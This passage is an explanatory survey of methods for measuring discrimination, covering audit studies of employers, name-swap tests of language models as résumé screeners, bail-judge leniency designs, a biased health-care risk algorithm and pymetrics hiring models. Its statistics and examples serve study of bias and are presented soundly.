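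Results for single employers were much less informative. No applicant got a callback from 1,103 of the 1,323 adverts. Of the remaining employers, 63 called back equal numbers from each group, 111 favoured white names and 46 favoured Black names. An employer who called one white applicant and no Black applicant may have been prejudiced or may simply have preferred that résumé.

The racial gap in callbacks grew from 2.3 percentage points among weaker résumés to 4.1 among stronger ones. White applicants' callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while Black applicants' rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. If the cause were statistical discrimination, better résumés should have narrowed the gap. But in the version of Phelps's model where employers trust one group's signals less, a good résumé helps that group less, so the wider gap does not prove that employers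 disliked Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that none of the existing theories explained all their findings well.

Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, reported an experiment large enough to study individual companies. At each of 108 large US firms, they chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. They sent 83,643 applications and counted any voicemail, email or text within 30 days as a contact.

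Firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The average gap across all applicants was still 2.1 percentage points after controlling for the other features that the researchers varied at random. Some later papers instead quote 1.6 points, which appears in one of the original regressions but applies only to a reference group of men under 40 with no associate degree, club or pronouns on their résumés.

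The impact ratio here is 0.92, well above four-fifths, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap in so large a sample. The proportional gap is much smaller than in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The gap in percentage points differs less between the two experiments, because employers contacted applicants almost three times as often in this one.

### How unevenly discrimination was spread across firms

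An average of 2.1 points could mean that every firm discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. The measured gaps can't settle this directly, because luck makes them vary even if all firms behave alike. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the variation that luck would produce:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

The true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5%. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one firm at most.

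Judging a single firm still requires caution. One of their methods pulls each firm's measured gap towards the average:

estimated gap = w × firm's measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap

The weight w is the variance of the true gaps divided by the sum of that variance and the firm's squared standard error. If a firm has a measured gap of 6 points with a standard error of 2, and the average gap is 2 points, then w is about 0.46 and the estimate of the firm's true gap is 3.8 points. Phelps's formula for an employer judging an applicant has the same form.

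The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the gaps cancelled out in the average. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points lower than for younger applicants.

Racial gaps were smaller at firms with higher profits per employee and at federal contractors. They were also much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, which suggests centralised hiring. These are correlations, but the last one fits the idea that fixed procedures leave less room for individual prejudice.

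The experiment tests an employer's whole process up to the first contact, including any software, so the gap may not come entirely from human bias. Of the 108 firms, 83 used an outside company's application system, and some of those systems screen applicants automatically. Kline and colleagues found that the choice of system explained little of the difference between firms. They print the share as 0.1%, but their standard deviations imply about 10%, which is still small. A problem common to all the systems would not show up in this comparison.

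### The same experiment on fourteen language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the mix of firms in Kline and colleagues' study, and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each advert, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to invite the applicant to a phone screening. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

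For gender, they compared male and female names within each race, which made 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured white or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names. "N.s." marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and "weak" marks a gap that loses significance after correcting for the number of models tested.

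| Model | Said yes in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 (weak) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
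| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 (weak) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 (weak) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured white and male names. The other models, all released in 2024 or later, each had either no significant gap or one in the opposite direction.

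McNemar's test shows whether such a gap could be luck. It ignores every pair in which both applicants got the same answer, since those pairs carry no information about which group the model favours. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of them (b) and only the Black-named applicant in 443 (c). If the name made no difference, the split would be close to 698 each. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

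χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12%. The two-proportion test for separate groups would give a z of about 8, while McNemar's result corresponds to a z of 13.6. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between jobs and between résumés. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 111 employers favoured one group and 46 favoured the other, which gives a χ² of 26.1.

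McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advert appears in four pairs. Gao and colleagues checked for this by resampling whole adverts and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

A model may react to names even if it shows no average gap between groups. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the white-named applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 904, a difference that could easily be due to chance (χ² = 0.6). But it gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be random variation in the output. Submitting each application twice under the same name would show how often the answer changes when the name does not, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a check.

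They write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the human one, which they quote as 1.6 points, but it is about equal to the original human average of 2.1 points. The relative size of a gap also depends on the acceptance rate. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio is about 0.98, but it rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25%, and its gender gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, below four-fifths.

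Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they observed only the models' outputs, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible. The evidence for the earlier pattern is also weak, because it comes from one model that accepted nearly everyone. They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause. But in their data, the correlation across the 13 models is about 0.3 and disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

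### Biases that depend on the advert, the question or the writing style

Experiments that vary the candidate's name but not the job advert can miss a bias that only some adverts trigger. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied the wording of the adverts and asked six small models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and cooperative wording partly reversed the effect. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates.

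These effects are large, but the prompts labelled each candidate by gender or race, which real résumés rarely do. When the researchers removed parts of the prompt, they found that this label was the main cause of the effects. The competitive adverts also had different job titles from the cooperative ones, such as Regional Director instead of Patient Care Coordinator, so the main gender comparison mixes the effect of the wording with that of the job.

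Whether an audit finds that a model favours men or women can also depend on what it asks the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked in separate prompts how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and generally rated women as more qualified. Yet most of the models offered women less pay. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and 11 cents in the industry where it was widest.

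Language models can also prefer their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger. After controlling for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. A self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, a difference of 82 percentage points.

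A model might choose its own summaries because they are better. To check this, Xu and colleagues had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who had written them. Three models chose their own summaries even when these readers preferred the human version. GPT-4o also preferred summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to its own. This suggests that part of the effect is a general preference for AI-written text, so the term "self-preference" may be too narrow.

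In simulated shortlisting, five human-written and five AI-written summaries competed for four interviews. Applicants who had used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. This preference could cause disparate impact if some groups use such tools less, even though the users of a particular chatbot are not a protected group.

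Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and used the majority vote.

| Model | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
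| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Neither remedy costs much or requires retraining, which supports the view that AI bias is comparatively easy to reduce. But the two small models can outvote the large one, which an employer presumably chose because its judgements are better. Xu and colleagues report how much the vote reduces bias but not whether it still picks the better summary.

### Why the results disagree

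The results differ partly because of the choice of model. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap in favour of Black names, while the bigger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none. But findings differ even for GPT-3.5. It favoured men in Gao and colleagues' experiment, while the models in Gerszberg and colleagues' study, which included GPT-3.5, mostly favoured women. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found no significant difference by race or gender in GPT-3.5.

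The size of the measured bias depends heavily on whether the model judges résumés separately or chooses between them. If a model slightly favours one version of a résumé but gives each version a separate yes or no, the preference matters only when the applicant is close to the cut-off, so the gap may be one or two points. If it has to choose between the two versions, the same preference can decide every case. Xu and colleagues' 82% and Gao and colleagues' 2.12 points therefore don't show that one bias is forty times stronger than the other. Real shortlisting falls between the two tasks, because applicants compete but are seldom identical.

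Small changes to the prompt also alter decisions. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, the share of applicants hired fell by between 15% and 40%. That moves the cut-off for hiring, so a slight preference decides the outcome for a different set of applicants.

Finally, the studies signal group membership in different ways, some through names that only suggest it and others through explicit labels such as "Hispanic American". In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, the pay gaps from two of the models were about twice as large when gender-neutral names came with pronouns as when the names themselves indicated gender.

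A model can also show no bias on average and still weigh qualifications differently for different groups. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for the freelance marketplace Malt. They created 10,800 profiles covering every combination of values for skills, experience, price, reputation and other attributes, and matched each with 16 projects. The names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Average differences between these groups were minimal, but the same qualification could add more to the score for one group than for another. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found something similar among employers, who rewarded good résumés more when the name sounded white.

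### What a matched application cannot show

Employers may infer class or family background from a name, as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. Class is therefore unlikely to explain the racial gap in callbacks, but the gap may still arise because employers associate a racial group with lower productivity. The results also may not apply to Black applicants who don't have distinctively Black names.

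The experiments on employers measure callbacks rather than hires, because a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. They also cover only advertised jobs, mostly entry-level or clerical ones, and miss hiring through personal contacts. Because each fictitious person applies for few jobs, the method can't measure systemic rejection, where the same person is rejected by every employer they apply to.

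The main weakness of the experiments on models is that they test a bare prompt rather than a deployed product. A commercial screener may remove names, extract skills and apply the employer's own requirements before any language model processes the application. The employer then sets a cut-off, and a recruiter may overrule the result. These steps could eliminate or widen a two-point gap found in the laboratory.

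Matched applications also cannot detect disparate impact, because they hold constant the differences that cause it. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications, so a name swap would find no bias. But when they counted applicants who scored at or above the median as selected, GPT-4o's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.77. The lowest for Eightfold's own model was 0.96, though the company stood to benefit from that comparison. GPT-4o's low ratio could reflect proxies for race in the résumés or real differences in qualifications, and finding out which requires data on how applicants perform.

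### The cost of testing people and testing models

Identifying one biased employer takes far more applications than measuring an average across many. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level:

number per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ gap²

With a contact rate of 24% and a gap of 2.1 percentage points, a test needs about 6,600 applications per group. Pairing reduces the number somewhat, but few employers advertise enough suitable jobs for such a test. Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 applications per firm and could identify individual firms that discriminated only by combining evidence from all 108 firms. Research assistants submitted most of the first wave by hand, and the pandemic then stopped the experiment for months.

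By the same standard, about 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap. Model judgements cost between $0.80 and $21 per thousand, according to Anzenberg and colleagues, so the 48,048 judgements in one of Gao and colleagues' race tests would cost between about $40 and $1,000. This confirms the prediction that a tester with access to a model can use name swaps to detect its bias much more quickly than they could detect bias in a single employer. Rejected applicants usually don't have access to an employer's configured system.

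Models are also easier to test repeatedly than human recruiters, who would become suspicious if they saw the same application three times. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every combination of profile and project three times, and only 2.48% of the scores varied, by at most one point out of ten. But results are not always this consistent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same prompt produced a yes from GPT-oss-120b for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and they do not explain the difference.

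Human bias can also be stable. Kline and colleagues found that firms with large racial gaps in one wave of applications tended to have them in other waves. A model's bias can change when the supplier or the employer replaces the model. According to Gao and colleagues' figures, an employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from favouring white names to favouring Black names, even with the same instructions. The employer would need to repeat the test with every new version.

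## What decision records show about staff and about deployed algorithms

Researchers use the records that organisations keep about real people to study decisions that fictitious applicants never face, such as those made in interviews, hospitals and courtrooms. These records are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody assigns real people's characteristics at random.

### Regression on personnel and case files

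Regression estimates the gap between groups among people who look alike in the records. For the payroll firm, an analyst could fit this formula to past decisions:

chance of advancing = baseline + g × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + w × years of experience

If g is −0.10, women were ten percentage points less likely to advance than men with the same experience. The analyst can add a term for any other fact in the file.

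Decision records can mislead when they omit facts that affected the decisions. Suppose the recruiter advances 80% of applicants who hold a payroll certificate and 30% of those who don't, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 24% of the women hold one, then 60% of the men and 42% of the women advance, matching the firm's actual figures. An analyst whose data omits certificates will find an 18-point gap and attribute it to bias by the recruiter. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

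Adding the certificate to the formula makes the gap disappear, but that can also be a mistake, known as included-variable bias. If the certificate is unrelated to how well clerks do the job, adding it hides an unfair requirement, as it would have done with the diploma rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The analyst has to judge which facts are legitimate grounds for a decision before using the regression to assess fairness.

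### The outcome test and how it misleads

The outcome test compares how people from different groups performed after they were selected. If the women a firm hires perform better than the men, the firm may have held women to a higher standard. The test requires only a record of who was selected and a fair measure of their performance, so there is no need to list everything the decision-maker knew.

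Its weakness is that it compares averages, while a hiring bar affects the applicants whose chances of success are close to it. Suppose a manager hires anyone from either group with at least a 60% chance of success. Among the applicants who meet the bar, everyone in group B has a 60% chance, while group A is split evenly between people with a 60% chance and people with a 90% chance.

success rate of A hires = (60% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 75%

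success rate of B hires = 60%

The test suggests that A applicants faced a higher bar, although the bar was the same for both groups. It can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. Suppose the manager raises the bar for B to 70%, and every B applicant hired has exactly a 70% chance of succeeding. B applicants now face the higher bar, but their success rate is still below A's 75%, so the test still suggests discrimination against A.

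Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the averages include people who were never close to the bar. A better version of the test compares only the people who barely cleared it. In the example, the weakest A hires succeed 60% of the time and the weakest B hires 70%, which correctly shows that B faced a higher bar.

Even the better version misses accurate statistical discrimination. In the example of Phelps's model, the employer expected productivity of 66 from one applicant and 62 from an applicant in another group with the same test score. If the employer hires everyone with an expected productivity of at least 65, it takes the first and rejects the second because of their groups. The borderline hires from both groups then perform equally well, so the comparison detects no discrimination.

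### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

Both versions of the outcome test use only the people who were selected, because nobody observes how the rejected would have done. This is called the selective labels problem. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) gets around it by comparing judges who differ in leniency.

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The judge's legal task is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. A fair system would release defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate, regardless of race. The records show which released defendants committed misconduct, but not what the detained defendants would have done.

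Suppose a judge handles 100 defendants from each of two groups and treats them alike:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, released | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, released | 10 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Total released | 82 | 74 |

The records contain only the released defendants and their behaviour, so an analyst can see the eight-point gap but cannot explain it. An analyst who also knew that 20% of all A defendants and 40% of all B defendants would commit misconduct could work out whether the judge discriminated. In group A, 80 of the 100 defendants would behave, and the judge released 72 of them, or 90%. The same calculation for group B also gives 90%, so the judge did not discriminate.

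Researchers can estimate the missing averages from the records of lenient judges. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, every judge sees a similar mix of people. For a judge who released everyone, the misconduct rate would equal the average risk. No such judge exists, but researchers can extend the trend among judges who release most defendants. If judges who release 80% of B defendants see misconduct from 30% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 35%, a judge who released all of them would see it from about 40%.

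Arnold and colleagues applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. A rotating calendar assigned judges to shifts, so the choice of judge was close to random for people arrested at the same time and place. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and shift, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, the gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct was 4.2 points, and differences in risk accounted for the other 2.6.

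At least 87% of the judges made decisions with some disparate impact. The impact tended to be larger among stricter judges, those who saw fewer Black defendants, and those who were not new to the job. A more detailed model of the judges' behaviour gave evidence of statistical discrimination, as well as of prejudice or mistaken beliefs.

The case also shows that a simple outcome test can get the direction of bias wrong. Judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants who posed the same risk. Yet released Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than released white defendants to commit misconduct, which, taken at face value, would suggest that judges had been too lenient with Black defendants.

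A raw gap can also understate bias. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) examined 89,751 court dockets from two Pennsylvania counties. It found that nearly all of the 50 most active magistrates were more willing to demand cash bail from Black defendants than from white defendants who were equally likely to skip trial, though the raw bail rates differed less. This evidence is less secure than the New York evidence because it depends on a statistical model of who would skip trial.

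The New York estimates take each defendant's risk as given, so they leave out any discrimination that raised that risk. If police arrest people more readily in Black neighbourhoods, for instance, a Black defendant is more likely to count as having committed misconduct. The judges also saw a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, which may account for part of the gap.

Few organisations could use this method, because it needs many decision-makers, cases assigned to them more or less at random, and an agreed measure of a good outcome. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) could not use it for immigrant defendants because its data covered too few judges and too few cases for each one. A firm with six recruiters would also have too few decision-makers.

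### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of bias in a deployed algorithm comes from American hospitals. Health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

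*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such tool at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them.

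The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and the patients' medical records. That allowed them to proceed as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.
2. They linked each score to the patient's actual health in the year it was meant to predict, using diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.
3. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.
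4. They repeated the comparison with medical costs in place of health.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need fairly. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

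Comparing costs explained why. Patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it did so accurately for both groups, so anyone who audited it only against that target would have passed it. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that mistrust or discrimination may reduce the care that Black patients receive.

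This case avoids the selective labels problem, because the hospital recorded patients' health whether or not they joined the programme. The programme might have improved the health of those who joined and so distorted the comparison, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### What changing the target achieved

To test the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients whose data was not used in training.

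| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, whom the programme was meant to help.

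The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve than the 46.5% often quoted from the same research, because the larger figure relies on patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. It comes from a simulation of removing the bias, which replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

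Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the paper's test suggests that the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

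The paper does not name the algorithm or its manufacturer. For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight of the top US health insurers and two major hospitals about the findings, and all declined to comment. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to use an improved target in a later version of the algorithm. In December 2019 Mullainathan, one of the researchers, wrote that his team was offering health systems free help to build an unbiased replacement, and that many had accepted.

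This is strong evidence that a single change to a model can remove most of a bias in its scores, but much weaker evidence that patients benefited. The 84% comes from the manufacturer's test data, and neither the paper nor Mullainathan's article reports how many more Black patients got a place on a programme.

### One vendor's models at 156 employers

The hospital study examined one algorithm with one target, but vendors of hiring software often build a separate model for each job, so a vendor's overall figures may reveal little about any one model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering December 2018 to December 2022. They include 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could ask for the removal of confidential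 information but could not veto the findings.

Applicants for these jobs play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how closely they resemble those employees. Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. They treated the rest as rejections because the average position attracts 2,404 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at people the model did not recommend.

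Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar figures and found no cause for concern.

The results for individual positions look different. Only 772 positions had enough data on race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Of these, 136 had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. With so many tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6% of the 772. After the correction, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact on Asian applicants and 1.75% on women.

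Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, while 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The figures differ because some people apply more than once. Someone who sends four applications, one of them to an affected position, counts as an affected applicant, but only a quarter of their applications are affected. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants.

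If the models had recommended Black applicants to the affected positions as often as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320.

### How an average can hide the gap

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs and another 1,000 from each apply for finance jobs:

| Job | A recommended | B recommended | Impact ratio | Disadvantaged group |
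|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | A |
| Finance | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | B |
| Both together | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | B |

Each model has a severe adverse impact, but the combined ratio looks acceptable because the models favour different groups. A B applicant who wants to work in finance is still at a disadvantage.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this was roughly the pattern they found. Their own counts seem to fit a slightly different explanation better, which is that a minority of positions with large gaps were obscured by many with small ones. After the correction, only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants. If large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, more positions should have shown adverse impact on white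 applicants.

An employer should ask for the impact ratio of the specific model it is buying. A vendor's overall figure can be accurate but give no information about that model, and New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow vendors to pool data across models.

The records don't show what caused the gaps. The models receive no names, photographs or résumés, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before clients use it. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and she points out that someone who has lived in poverty may approach risk differently. She also suspects that many of the employees used as training examples came from workforces with little diversity.

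Missing data makes the totals uncertain. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and more than half of the positions dropped out of the analysis for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, since they could not count affected people who left the question blank. They are right about the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. The applicants also came from many countries, and the US four-fifths rule does not apply to jobs in most of them.

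### Rejected from every position

The same records offer a first large test of whether sharing a vendor leads to systemic rejection. Some systemic rejection would occur by chance even if every employer decided independently. For an applicant to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance is:

chance of rejection from all k = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If the observed rate is higher than this, the decisions are correlated.

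Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none. As a rough comparison, if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, only about 3% would have been recommended for none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rate from the positions people actually applied to, and the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

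This is partly because 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one company would automatically fail at any other that used the same model. But few people applied to two employers with the same model. The more common reason is that pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different models that give similar weight to the same results will tend to reject the same people.

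The 4% is only about 20 people, since 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. Most applicants (84%) applied just once. The researchers therefore also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Of the 939 people with usable results, none failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

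### Do separate employers reject people independently?

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The share of fictitious applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among those with four applications, 28.9% got no response from any employer, against an expected 33.3%. With twelve applications, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

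The researchers suggest that excess systemic rejection may be distinctive to centralised algorithms. The comparison is too weak to support this, because Kline and colleagues rarely sent the same résumé twice in their experiment. To create repeat applicants, Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as coming from the same person if they shared a name and a few other characteristics, such as age group and club membership, even if the rest of the résumé differed.

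Real applicants bring the same strengths and weaknesses to each application. An applicant with poor references may be rejected by ten unconnected firms because ten recruiters each notice the same problem. A matched-application experiment removes most such differences between applicants, so its results should be roughly independent across firms. Independent results therefore don't show that human recruiters would make independent decisions about real applicants.

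Some of the people rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data may also have been unsuitable for every job they tried, and the researchers had no measure of job performance to check this. The records show that models from one vendor agree with each other more than chance would predict, but it is still unknown whether they agree more than recruiters would.

### Is uniform rejection a wrong in itself?

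Some philosophers object to a market in which every employer uses the same model, even if it is right exactly as often as a varied set of recruiters would be. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) traces the main argument to Kathleen Creel, who also co-wrote the pymetrics study. In her view, people whom every employer screens out are never considered by a human, and they could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would spread the rejections more widely. She suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening.

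Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however candidates are selected. Rejection by one firm also does not guarantee rejection by the next, since the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate left when the second one hires. They work through a case with three candidates and two firms that hire in turn. A given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if they don't, so the risk is one in three either way.

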